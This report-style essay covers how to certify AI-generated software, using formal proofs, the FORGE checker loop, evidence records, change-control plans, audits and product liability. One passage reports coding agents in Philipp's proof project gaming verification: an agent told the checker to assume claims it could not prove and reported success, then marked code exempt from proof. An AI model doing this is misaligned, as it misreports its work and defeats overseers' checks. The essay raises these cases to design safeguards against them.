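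These records are good evidence when producing them forces somebody to think. An engineer who links a line of the program to a requirement has to ask why the line is there, and sometimes discovers that it shouldn't be. The finished table matters less than the understanding the engineer gained by making it. An AI agent can produce the same table in seconds without anybody gaining that understanding, which is how Kemper's "vibe compliance" works. Training records have a similar problem, because neither the clinic owner nor the parent has software training to record.

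Some records keep their value because the maker does not write them. A hosting company's log can show which version was live on a given day and which tests it passed, but not whether anybody understood the program. A scheme therefore still needs the interview or some stronger technical evidence.

### Why a language model is hard to qualify as a tool

Programmers trusted tools to write parts of their programs long before AI. A compiler, for example, translates program code into processor instructions, and few programmers read the result. Developers of aircraft software must get such a tool qualified before relying on it without fully checking its output by hand, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains. Qualification is more demanding when the tool's errors could do more damage.

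A companion to the avionics guidance, DO-330, sets out the process. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that searches programs for errors, describes what that tool would need:

- a document that says what the tool should do and where its abilities end
- a plan for verifying that it does so
- a process for reporting and resolving faults
- controls to ensure that developers use the version that qualified

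All of these are difficult for a language model. Nobody can state in advance what it should write for every possible request, and it may write a different program each time it gets the same request. Many of its faults are tendencies, such as failing to check who may see which data, so its developer cannot list them and fix them one by one.

Version control is difficult too. According to the survey, each release that changes what the survey's own tool can do may need a new qualification. AI models change often, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company running a model may update it outside the control of the people who depend on it. The clinic owner may not know which model wrote last week's change.

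Freezing the model would help with this last problem only. One could also measure how often a fixed model does one kind of task correctly, using the same arithmetic as for testing. Tan calculates that 299 checked results without an error would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% are wrong, and that getting below 0.1% would take 2,995. These figures apply only to that version of the model and to a steady supply of similar tasks, so they would not apply to an insulin app that a parent builds once.

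Under the rule on tools, developers need to qualify a tool only if they don't fully check its output, so they can use an unqualified AI to write the program and put their effort into checking the program. The most thorough check available is formal proof.

### Proofs written by AI

A formal proof starts from a specification, a precise statement in mathematical logic of what the program must do. One specification for the insulin app might be that it never sends the pump a dose above the patient's limit. A proof establishes this for every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. A proof checker then verifies each step. In some systems, this check depends only on a small program called the kernel, which rejects any proof with a gap, so people can rely on an AI's proof without trusting the AI.

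Formal proof used to require too much expert time for most software, because a single difficult step could take days. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) lists earlier automatic systems that proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted. Kan and colleagues gave an ordinary coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, one theorem at a time. Whenever the checker rejected a proof, the agent saw the error and tried again, up to thirty times.

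The agent proved all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. It also proved all 217 theorems in a set about the safety of standard Rust components. Iris is public, so the model may have seen human proofs of these theorems in training. But the agent proved another 72 theorems that nobody had yet ported to the version of Iris for another proof system, which makes memorization a less likely explanation.

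Philipp had AI agents write new encryption and secure messaging software and prove things about it at the same time. The checker confirmed 49,280 separate claims. One encryption component took about six hours of human supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer who had built something similar. In this single comparison, the AI route took about 40 times less labour, or 20 times less after counting the work of reviewing and of preparing the agents' instructions. For most of the software, the agents proved only that it would not crash or read memory it shouldn't, which is much less than proving that it does its job.

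The agents also cheated. When one could not prove some claims, it instructed the checker to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began marking parts of the program as exempt from proof. Exemptions are sometimes legitimate, so Philipp's remedy is human review. A certifier should therefore ask for a list of everything a proof assumes or leaves out.

### FORGE

Most proof systems require special programming languages that few companies use. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, which applies formal checks to vibe-coded programs in Java, a common language. It works in a loop:

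1. An AI writes a controller from a numbered list of requirements, keeping to a simple structure that software can analyse.
2. FORGE translates the controller into mathematical models.
3. Three checkers examine the models. One checks each action against its stated conditions, another searches for situations in which the controller gets stuck, and the last proves general properties such as the absence of dead ends.
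4. FORGE turns any failure into instructions for the AI, which corrects the program.

Wei and colleagues tried this on controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for gas leaks. The programs had between 221 and 618 lines.

| Condition | Runs that passed all three checkers |
|---|---|
| Full loop | 15 of 15, after two or three rounds |
| One attempt with no feedback | 0 of 30 |
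| Loop with the checkers' results hidden from the AI | 0 of 15 |

In the last condition, the AI still learned about ordinary errors, such as a program that would not compile. The comparison is therefore good evidence that feedback from the checkers caused the difference in results, at least for small controllers of this type. In some runs only one checker found anything wrong, so dropping it would have let a faulty program pass.

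Early versions of FORGE could produce empty specifications, such as a condition that is always true, which a checker passes without proving anything about the program. Wei and colleagues added an audit to catch them. Any scheme that accepts proofs needs a similar audit, because otherwise a maker could receive a certificate without proving anything about its software.

Wei and colleagues describe their results as evidence towards certification, not certification itself. They have not shown that the mathematical models always mean the same as the Java program, and their tools have no formal qualification. FORGE also checks that, for each requirement, some part of the program is claimed to meet it, but this check would not reveal a requirement that the AI had implemented wrongly.

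### A correct proof of the wrong specification

A proof can show that a program matches its specification even when the specification isn't what people wanted. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that traditional verification methods offer little help in detecting this problem.

In Philipp's project, for example, an agent wrote a program for SSH, a standard way to log in to another computer securely. The agent swapped two items in the formula for the encryption keys. The checker accepted every proof because nobody had specified the order of the items, and the program appeared to connect. The mistake became evident only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an SSH program written by other people.

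A similar problem would affect the insulin app. An AI could probably prove that no dose exceeds the maximum in the app's settings, but that maximum was chosen for an eight-year-old. A better specification would require that no dose exceed the limit a doctor has set for this patient, and that the app give no dose without such a limit. It would also need to cover doses given too close together.

Ma and colleagues found that giving Claude Opus 4.8 a correct specification raised the share of problems it solved from 85% to about 95%. Having the model write its own specification did not improve the share. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by other AI models, and the most common fault was covering only part of the behaviour that mattered. Newer models may do better, but people would still have to decide whether a specification describes what they want.

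With a proof, the reviewer therefore checks the specification instead of the program, and the specification is often much shorter. The clinic system's most important rule is a single sentence, "No clinic can see another clinic's patients." A diabetes specialist who cannot program could check the dosing rules in plain language, but someone else would have to confirm that the logical version means the same thing.

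Ma and colleagues also test specifications by checking that the original faulty program fails. A certifier could ask the parent to remove the doctor's limit from a copy of the app and show that the proof no longer works. If the proof still works, the specification is too weak. Proofs also need upkeep because a change to the program can invalidate them, as *ProofCoder* (2026) observes.

### Recording what the AI did

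Different parts of one project can rest on different kinds of evidence, and a certificate for the whole would hide this. Tan's framework, from October 2026, divides the work into units and keeps a record for each one. The record contains:

- the requirement, in the words of the regulation or the design
- the precise version of that requirement that somebody approved for checking, and what it covers
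- the AI's role
- the check that decides whether to accept the result, and what passing it guarantees
- what happens if the result fails
- the conditions that the check depends on, each with its evidence

Tan labels the evidence for each condition as proof, data, an authorised person's decision, or engineering support such as testing. The AI may not take part in a unit until every condition has adequate evidence. Until then, people do that work as before.

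Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, which had 17 units of work:

| The AI's role | Who or what accepts the result | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the result | A fixed check with a yes-or-no answer | 1 |
| Produces the result | A statistical check, calibrated on many similar results | 0 |
| Drafts the result | A named person with authority to accept it | 4 |
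| Gives advice only | A named person, who produces the result | 6 |
| None, because an established tool already does the job | The established tool, within its known limits | 6 |
| None, for other reasons | The people who do the work | 0 |

A fixed check measures a shape more reliably than a person does, but it cannot determine whether the shape suits its purpose, so the rows are not a ranking.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program that generated the wing part's shape, and the shape passed all 23 geometric checks on the first attempt. The part did not pass on stress, although the highest stress that counted was 247 megapascals, about half the permitted 469. That figure had risen from 183 when the computer divided the part into smaller pieces for a more accurate calculation, and the rules Tan had fixed in advance allowed a change of only 5%. The question therefore went to human judgement.

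The rules allowed for an unreliable reading at one end of the part, but it appeared at the other end. Tan recorded this gap in the specification and did not change the rules. It would have been easy to change them after seeing the result, and a certifier reading only the final report might not have noticed. Because Tan both wrote the rules and made the judgements, in a single trial, the study shows that the method is workable but gives no evidence that it makes products safer.

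For the insulin app, the most important record would cover the requirement that no patient receives more than the dose limit a doctor has set. An AI could write the program code and the proof, a proof checker would accept or reject them, and the pump would return to its ordinary programmed rate if the app failed. No proof could establish that the doctor had entered the right limit, so the record would list this as one of its conditions. A certifier could then see which part of the app's safety depends on the proof and which part depends on the doctor's entry.

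Keeping such records for every part of every program would cost more than most software is worth. In the lower tiers, it would be enough to record which model wrote the parts that handle sensitive data or control equipment.

### Matching the evidence to the tier

The stronger kinds of evidence make sense mainly for small parts of a program that can do serious harm. AI-written proofs may soon be cheap enough for the middle tiers too. The clinic owner, who cannot name anyone who has read her system's code, could offer a proof that the clinics' records stay separate. The proof would depend on the database and login software working as documented. The hosting company could have that tested once for all its customers.

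The table applies this to the three cases. The insulin app has two columns because a parent who uses it at home under limits exposes one child to its faults, while sharing it exposes hundreds.

| Evidence | Chore rota, case (a): lowest tier | Clinic system, case (b): middle tier | Insulin app, case (c), at home: limited use | Insulin app, case (c), shared: highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scanning | Every version, by the host | Every version, by the host | Every version | Every version |
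| Tests | The maker tries it out | Attempts by an outsider to reach another clinic's records | Simulated days for that child, then supervised use | Simulated patients of every age the app accepts, plus a trial with real patients |
| Human review | None | A competent person reads the parts that control access | The child's doctor sets the dose limit | An engineer and a diabetes specialist review the dosing rules and the program code for them |
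| Process records | None | History of versions, list of hazards, tested backups | Log of changes and doses | Each hazard traced to a requirement, program code and a test |
| Tool qualification | None | None | None | The proof checker, but not the AI |
| Formal proof | None | Separation of the clinics' records, if no competent person has read the system | Optional | No dose above the patient's own limit, and no doses too close together |
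| Record of the AI's part | None | Which model wrote the parts that handle records | Which model wrote the dosing part | A full record for each part that affects the dose |

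## Keeping certificates valid when software is cheap to make and change

A scan, test, proof or signature applies to one version of a program on the day somebody checked it. That limit matters little for buildings, which change slowly, but the clinic owner in case (b) changes her system most weeks. Anyone designing a certification scheme for such software has to know how many assessments to expect and what happens to a certificate when the program changes.

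### How many assessors the volume would need

EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that programmers saved 7.38 billion sets of changes in September 2026 on GitHub, a website for storing code and tracking changes to it. That was more than five times as many as a year earlier. AI agents wrote the first draft of over 40% of that month's proposals to merge a change into a project's main version, up from 17% in March. These counts include abandoned experiments and code that no certifier would need to see, but no certifier can increase its staff fivefold every year.

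Expert review moves at a different pace. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, counted 168 such devices in 2024, a record. The median time from application to decision was 162 days. These devices contain an AI model, which is different from having program code that an AI wrote, but they show how long careful review of medical software takes. The 162 days are elapsed time and not hours of work, so an estimate of staffing has to rest on assumptions:

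| | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New projects on Lovable | 1.2 million a week | The company's figure for November 2026 |
| Projects that need an outside assessment | 1 in 1,000, or 62,400 a year | Assumption |
| First assessment | 100 hours | Assumption |
| Recheck after a change | 5 hours | Assumption |
| Changes to each product | 50 a year | Assumption, modelled on the clinic system |
| One assessor's working time | 1,600 hours a year | Assumption |
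| Assessors needed for first assessments | 3,900 | Calculated |
| Assessors needed for rechecks | 9,750 | Calculated |

One company's customers would therefore need more than 13,000 assessors, most of them to recheck changes. If only one project in 10,000 needed an assessment, they would still need about 1,400. Rechecks would also increase every year as older products stayed in use.

Even Apple's much lighter review of phone apps seems to be under strain. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (2026) reports 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. OECD's *AI-Powered Vibe Coding Overwhelms Apple's App Store Review Process* (2026) reports resulting delays of up to 30 days, but it is an AI-written summary and gives no typical delay. According to 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* (2026), Apple is using AI to help with the reviews.

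### What a change does to a certificate

A small change can invalidate a careful assessment. Suppose the parent in case (c) asks the AI to make the insulin app respond faster, and the AI has it calculate a dose every minute instead of every five. Each dose is still within the limit the assessors tested, but the child could now receive five times as many doses. Most changes are harmless, but a certifier cannot tell which ones are without examining them.

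If every change cancels the certificate, makers have a reason to put off security patches, as happens with Common Criteria. If the certificate survives every change, it soon describes a version no longer in use. The EU's rule on substantial modification falls between these extremes but relies on the maker to judge whether a change has raised the risk. Certifiers can instead approve kinds of change in advance, certify the tool or the maker, rerun the checks on every version, or audit a random sample.

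### Approving kinds of change in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must normally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, when Congress wrote the idea into law, makers have been able to include a predetermined change control plan in an application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, asks for three parts:

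1. A description of each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with the pass marks fixed in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will control the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any change that the plan describes and that passes the plan's tests. The maker has to compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous version. Otherwise a device could get slightly worse with every update without ever failing a test.

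The guidance gives invented examples of what a plan does and does not allow:

| Software | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for patients in intensive care | Retraining that cuts false alarms and still catches emergencies about as reliably | Claiming that it can now predict emergencies before they begin |
| Analysis of skin lesions for doctors | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set minimum | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
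| Advice on ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, judged against a different standard from the one in the plan |

Makers have begun to use these plans. One maker used its plan to update Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original, on patients whose data was not used in the retraining.

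A closer parallel to case (c) is DBLG2, an Android app by the French company Diabeloop that calculates an insulin dose every five minutes and sends it to a pump. FDA (2025) cleared the app and its change plan together on 19 December, 249 days after receiving the application. The clearance covers only people aged 12 and over, and the instructions rule out anyone who needs less than eight units of insulin a day, which would exclude many small children. Diabeloop could point to Tidepool Loop as a similar app already on the market, which may be one reason DBLG2's review took a third as long as Tidepool Loop's. The 510k Database listing *K203689 Tidepool Loop* shows no change plan. But the FDA let that app work with new pumps and sensors that met criteria the agency had cleared in advance, according to a statement quoted by The Hospitalist.

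Only 28 of the 168 devices in the 2024 study had a change plan. Almarie and colleagues suggest that makers are unsure how to use these plans, though the final guidance came out only in December of that year.

That guidance covers devices that contain AI, but the law firm King & Spalding describes a separate FDA draft on plans for medical devices, which would also suit AI-built software that contains no AI. The harder problem is that a plan should contain only a few specific changes, while a vibe coder rarely knows what next month's prompts will be, and the clinic owner could not list them.

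She could list the parts that no change may touch, such as the login system and the rules on who sees which records. The hosting company could compare each new version with the approved one and hold back any that altered those parts. If nine in ten changes went through this way, the number of assessors doing rechecks would fall from 9,750 to 975, although somebody would first have to read the plans. The protected parts would also have to enforce the access rules themselves, because otherwise a new page for exporting data could leak records without changing those parts.

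### Certifying the tool or the maker

It is hard to qualify a language model so that one approval could cover every program it writes, and any figure for its reliability is an average. Suppose tests showed that 98% of the apps a service generates keep each user's records separate. At 1.2 million projects a week, 24,000 would not, and a clinic could not tell whether its app was one of them.

Certifying the platform that runs the programs is more promising. ITPro reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has asked what kind of hosting platform could protect an organisation's data even when the code running on it is poor. One answer is a database that releases a clinic's records only to people who have logged in from that clinic, whatever the app requests. A laboratory's test of that rule would stay valid through the clinic owner's weekly changes to the app, as long as neither she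 nor her AI could switch the rule off. The platform could not catch mistakes inside a single clinic, such as an allergy recorded under the wrong patient.

A certifier can also examine how a maker works. The FDA's change plans depend on this, because makers must carry out each planned change under a quality system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product. For devices that go through the strictest approval route, the FDA must refuse a plan if the maker's procedures fall short.

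This suits companies with settled procedures and enough staff to follow them, but many people who build with AI have neither. In a survey by Lovable, eight in ten respondents intended to earn money from what they had built, so many would count as sellers under rules like the EU's. A certifier inspecting the clinic owner's process would see little more than her typing requests and trying out the results.

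### Rerunning the checks on every version

Professional programmers already check most changes automatically. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* describes how uploading a change sets off tests and security scans, and the new version goes live if it passes. This takes a large and growing amount of computing. Willison (2026) quotes GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, who said in April that use of GitHub's automation service had grown from a billion minutes a week in 2025 to 2.1 billion minutes so far that week.

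A certifier could build on this by approving a set of checks once and having a computer run them on every version. Under the certificate, the certifier's digital signature on a version would mean that it had passed those checks. For the insulin app, the checks could include the proof that no dose exceeds the patient's own limit. A family whose AI had rewritten the dose calculation could submit its version and get a signature if the proof still held. A signature would not show that the rewritten version gave enough insulin unless the checks covered that too.

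Neither the maker nor the maker's AI should be able to edit the checks, because an agent under pressure to release a version might cheat, as Philipp's did. For the same reason, any version that adds an assumption or an exemption should fail until a person has looked at it.

The checks can also become outdated as the program changes. If the clinic owner adds card payments, the old checks may all pass because none of them covers card numbers. The host would need to block any version that starts collecting a new kind of sensitive data, and a person would need to decide what extra checks it requires.

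A small business could afford frequent security tests. According to Sacra, Lovable sells these tests, which are attempts to break into an app, for $100 each. Weekly tests would cost the clinic owner $5,200 a year, or about $430 for each of her twelve clinics, while a single Common Criteria evaluation would cost $20,000 per clinic. A $100 test probably includes little of a human expert's time, so it can't replace a first assessment, but it could show whether last week's change created an obvious vulnerability.

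### Random audits and the size of the penalty

A regulator could let makers declare that they have done the required checks, then audit a few of them at random. A maker who thinks only about money will skip the checks if the saving is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If skipping saves €2,000 a year and the regulator audits one product in 200 each year, the penalty must exceed €2,000 × 200, or €400,000, to deter such a maker.

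The table shows how that figure falls as audits become more common. It uses the 62,400 products from the earlier estimate and assumes each audit takes 100 hours.

| Products audited each year | Penalty must exceed | Assessors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | €400,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 50 | €100,000 | 78 |
| 1 in 10 | €20,000 | 390 |
| 1 in 5 | €10,000 | 780 |

Twenty assessors are far fewer than the 3,900 needed to assess every product once. But most hobbyists could not pay a €400,000 penalty, and a maker with savings of €10,000 would lose no more to a €400,000 penalty than to a €10,000 one. To deter that maker, the regulator would have to audit one product in five. The table also assumes that an audit always finds the violation. If audits found only half of the violations, each penalty would have to double.

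Taking the product offline is a penalty that even a poor maker would feel. If the clinic system earns €1,500 a month, six months offline would cost the owner €9,000, which is still far below the penalty needed when the chance of an audit is one in 200. The regulator would do better to audit the products that can do the most harm much more often, so that it could combine smaller penalties with a real chance of being caught.

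Makers do not think only about money. The parent in case (c) saves nothing by leaving the maximum dose too high for a toddler, and doesn't know it is a problem. People cannot be deterred from a mistake they are unaware of, so an audit of such makers should begin with a warning and time to fix the fault, unless somebody is in immediate danger.

Random audits would let the regulator estimate how common serious faults are, even if they deterred nobody. Auditing one in 200 of the 62,400 products would take 312 audits. If none of them found a serious fault, the regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the products had one that an audit could detect. Audits prompted by complaints could not provide this estimate, because they start with products that are already suspect. But a random sample has to be drawn from a list. Hosting companies could supply one for the apps they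 run, but nobody has a list of the families using the insulin app.

The four options cover different parts of the two cases that need a certificate:

| | Clinic system, case (b) | Insulin app, case (c), once shared |
|---|---|---|
| Change plan | New screens and appointment types go live, but changes to access rules wait | New phones and pumps that pass fixed tests, but no new age groups or dosing rules |
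| Certified platform | Separates the clinics' records | No host, so only the pump can play this part |
| Checks on every version | Attempts to reach another clinic's records | Proof of the dose limit, including for versions that families have altered |
| Random audit | Workable, with the threat of going offline | Hardly possible, because no regulator knows who has installed it |

### Certificates that age while the software stays the same

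A certificate can also go out of date even when nobody changes the program. Assessors can look only for flaws they know how to find, and people keep finding new ones. Most of the known flaws in the certified products that Janovsky and colleagues studied became public only after certification.

AI is speeding this up. *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance published in June by New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC, notes that the most advanced models can find vulnerabilities in software. Attackers are increasingly using AI to find and exploit flaws, and they are taking less time to use a flaw once it is discovered. The agency advises organisations to assume that somebody will break in. It expects AI to search open-source software especially heavily, since anyone can read the code. That includes the insulin app, because the parent posted its code online.

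The amount of software to search is growing as well. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the amount of code in systems doubles every 42 months on average. If the number of defects per line stays as steady as it has been, the total number of defects doubles at the same rate.

Software certificates therefore need an expiry date and a public record showing whether each is still valid. The certifier should rerun the checks with the latest tools even when the program has not changed, because a version that passed in January may fail in June. The certificate should also set a deadline for fixing serious flaws and lapse if the maker misses it. If a parent who made an app stops maintaining it, the certificate could then lapse without an inspector having to notice.

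Some evidence stays valid much longer. A proof that no dose exceeds the patient's limit remains correct as long as the program doesn't change and the proof's assumptions hold. One assumption might be that only the family's phone can send commands to the pump, and a newly discovered flaw in the phone could make it false. The app would then need a patch within days, but a full review of a dosing app could take months. A change plan can allow security patches without a full review if they leave the dosing code untouched and pass every automatic check.

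### Whether cheap generation also makes checking cheap

The main objection to this worry about volume is that AI also makes checking cheaper. An AI agent can write tests, attack a program or construct a proof for a small fraction of what an expert's time costs. Philipp's encryption component, for example, took hours of human supervision instead of weeks of work. If the cost of checking software falls as fast as the cost of writing it, certifiers could keep up.

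This is largely right where a computer can check whether a program passes. A rule such as "no clinic can see another clinic's patients" has to be worded carefully only once. A computer can then check every version against it and, with small changes to the rule, thousands of similar systems. If nobody has to read the programs, the thousand-fold increase in their number hardly matters.

Total spending on checks may still rise. The number of changes saved on GitHub grew more than fivefold in a year, so if each one needed a check, the cost per check would have to fall by more than 80% a year to keep spending level. The checks would also need computing capacity. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that GitHub needed 4 million more processor cores to cope with the growth.

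Cheap checking helps attackers as much as makers, so it protects users only if the maker checks first and acts on the results. The New Zealand agency warns that an organisation using AI to find flaws also needs a way to filter out false alarms, decide what to fix first and make the repairs. It recommends having people with security experience guide the AI and confirm its findings. The clinic owner can buy a $100 test every week, but she has nobody with that experience to act on the results.

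Some checks remain slow because computers can't supply the answers. An AI could rewrite the insulin app for toddlers in minutes, but a trial like the one in New Zealand would still take 24 weeks and require real children and their families to take part. A diabetes specialist would still have to decide what dose is safe to try on the first child.

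## Finding who answers for software that no one person wrote

The specialist who chose that first dose would answer for it, as the engineer in responsible charge answers for a bridge. An AI-built program may have no such person. One person typed the prompts, one company trained the model that wrote the code, another hosts the program, strangers wrote the components it imports, and a business relies on it every day, yet perhaps none of them has read the code.

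Feng, Damevski and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver*, separate access to software-making from control over it. AI gives far more people access, because almost anyone can now produce a program. But they argue that fewer people may end up with control, meaning the ability to inspect the program, judge whether it suits its purpose, maintain it and answer for the consequences. Their evidence is a single panel discussion, but the clinic owner in case (b) fits their account, since she can add any feature she can describe but cannot tell what else it does.

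### A leak from the clinic system

Suppose she asks the AI for a page that lets each clinic download its own patient list. The AI writes a working page, using a free component to produce the spreadsheets. But the page logs in to the database with an administrator's password, which overrides the rule that each clinic sees only its own patients. It also takes the clinic's number from the web address. A receptionist at clinic 7 changes the number to 8, gets clinic 8's list, and eventually downloads the records of all nine thousand patients.

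The table shows each party's position. The terms of service are invented, like the rest of the case, but are of a familiar kind.

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew | What it promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | What to ask for and when to publish it | That the download worked for her own clinic | Secure records, with compensation capped at a year's fees |
| The AI company | How the model writes programs | That its models sometimes omit access checks, but nothing about this page | Nothing about accuracy; customers must check the output |
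| The hosting company | The database, the logins and what the administrator's password could do | That the app held health records, if it looked | A working service; customers answer for what they build |
| The component's authors | The spreadsheet component, which did its job | Nothing about the clinics | Nothing; they gave it away without a warranty |
| The subscribing clinics | Whether to subscribe, and which staff had logins | What the owner told them | Confidentiality, to their patients |

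Each party can blame another with some justification. The owner published a page that nobody had checked, but the hosting company could have prevented the leak more cheaply by keeping the administrator's password away from generated pages, which would have protected every customer at once. The company's terms nevertheless leave the whole risk with the owner, who was the least able to see it.

### Who answers under EU law

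EU data protection law covers the leak itself. The clinics have to answer to their patients because they decide what patient information to record and why. The owner also has duties because she stores the records for the clinics. Patients can claim for distress as well as lost money.

Someone also has to be able to pay. If a court awarded each patient €300, the total would be €2.7 million. A system with revenue of €1,500 a month would take 150 years to earn that much.

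Other kinds of harm fall under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law. Under both laws, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. The new directive expressly includes software as a product, whether people install it or subscribe to it and use it in a browser. The clinic system is therefore a product under the directive, although the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover it because staff use it only in a browser.

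A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts their name on it. The owner is the manufacturer whether she or the AI wrote the program, so a court would not need to decide which of them did. If one of the clinics put its logo on the system and offered it to patients as its own, the clinic would also be a manufacturer.

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's new law takes effect that day and covers apps, software and AI systems. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot use the directive against a company until the country puts it into national law.

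The new rules apply only to products marketed after that date. The clinic system went on sale earlier, so the old law, which left it unclear whether software was a product, probably applies until the owner substantially modifies the system. Adding patient records to a booking system would have counted as a substantial modification.

#### Which harms count

The directive covers fewer of the clinic system's likely failures than its broad definition of a product suggests:

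| Failure | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger reads the patients' records | No | A privacy breach is not enough by itself |
| A month of treatment notes disappears | No | Lost data counts only if nobody used it for professional purposes |
| An allergy appears under the wrong patient, and the right one has a severe reaction | Yes | It is a personal injury |

Only individuals can claim, so the clinics could not recover lost business this way. In the first row, a patient who became mentally ill because of the leak might still have a claim, because medically recognised psychological harm counts as an injury.

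#### How a patient would prove a case

The patient with the allergic reaction would have to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, which sounds hopeless when even the owner can't explain the program. The directive eases this in several ways:

- A court can order the owner to hand over evidence, including documents that she would have to write for the purpose. If she does not, the court presumes that the system was defective.
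- The court also presumes a defect if the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The owner may try to rebut any of these presumptions, but she would need evidence about a program she has never read. Not knowing about a defect would not excuse her either. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available.

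She is also liable for defects her updates introduce and for security updates she should have supplied but didn't. If an attacker exploits a flaw, her liability to the injured person stays the same. Contracts can't limit that liability, and national law can't cap it. Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

#### The other parties in the chain

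If the fault were in the hosting company's login system, the patient could claim the full amount from either the hosting company or the owner. If it were in the free spreadsheet component, only the owner would be liable, because the directive does not apply to authors who give software away outside any commercial activity.

The AI company's position is less clear. The directive treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers only of their own systems, and the model is not part of the clinic system in the way the logins are. A patient would have to argue that the coding tool was defective because it wrote an unsafe page. The AI company would reply that no one is entitled to expect faultless programs from a tool when its terms instruct customers to check its output. Under the directive, warnings alone do not excuse a defective product, but the text does not settle how much safety the public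 may expect from a program that writes other programs.

### The insulin app, which nobody sold

The parent in case (c) gives the app away and has no business connected with it, so the directive does not apply, even if a child dies. It also does not apply to a family whose AI rewrites the dose calculation for the family's own use. If a company built the parent's program into a product and sold it, the company would be liable for the flaw and the parent would not.

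If the parent charged a small fee, or asked for personal data in return and used it for more than keeping the app secure and working, the directive would apply in full, with no cap on compensation. The stated reason for exempting free software is to avoid hampering research and innovation. Another argument is fairness, since a volunteer, unlike a seller, can't add the cost of compensation to the price. But the toddler faces the same dose in both cases. An injured child's family could still sue the parent for carelessness under ordinary national law, but would have to prove the carelessness.

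The pump's manufacturer may be the only business that can be sued. It would not be liable for the app merely because its pump can connect to one. But a court judging whether the pump is safe must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, and do-it-yourself programs such as OpenAPS make that use foreseeable. A lawyer could argue that a pump is itself defective if it delivers a lethal dose on any app's command. The manufacturer could respond by setting a maximum dose inside the pump, or by blocking all outside apps, which would also end the programs that have helped people.

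### Negligence and contract in the United States

Kemper (2025) explains in *When the Vibes Are Off* that the United States has no general product security law, only rules for particular sectors. Federal health privacy rules would probably bind the clinics and the owner, but patients cannot sue under them.

American courts also hold manufacturers of defective goods liable without proof of carelessness, but they have disagreed about whether this rule covers software. A patient might therefore have to prove negligence, meaning that the owner did not take reasonable care. The owner's lawyer would say that she did what ordinary users of the tool do, and the patient's lawyer would reply that selling a medical records system no competent person has examined is careless in itself. A recognised certificate for such systems would make the patient's argument much easier, because the owner would have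 had an obvious way to take care.

Contracts decide most disputes between the businesses. Kemper notes that many software companies avoid liability by limiting their warranties. If each of the twelve clinics pays $125 a month and the owner's terms cap compensation at a year's fees, a clinic can recover at most $1,500. With an average of 750 patients per clinic, that is $2 a patient, barely enough to send each one a letter about the leak. What the owner could recover from the hosting company or the AI company would be just as limited if their terms have similar caps.

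A large buyer such as a hospital chain can refuse such terms and insist on an audit and a higher liability cap, but a clinic with four staff accepts the standard contract or goes without the software. Small customers cannot easily choose a safer product because they cannot see how secure each one is, so careful makers get little reward.

The patients did not agree to any of these terms, so the caps do not bind them. But people whose records leaked often cannot persuade an American court that they suffered a harm it can compensate if they have lost no money and suffered no illness.

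### Whether diffuse authorship is new

The link between authors and responsibility was already weak before AI. A commercial program from 2015 could contain hundreds of free components by people the seller had never met. Nobody knows which worker tightened a particular bolt on a car, and the clinic owner is easier to identify than that worker. Strict product liability exists partly because a customer could not find out, and it makes the manufacturer pay without requiring anyone to identify the worker.

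This argument is right about compensation. Legislators do not need a new theory of authorship for AI-built software, since the EU managed by widening its definition of a product. But the final seller used to be a large company with money, insurance and lawyers, and now it can be an individual such as a physiotherapist.

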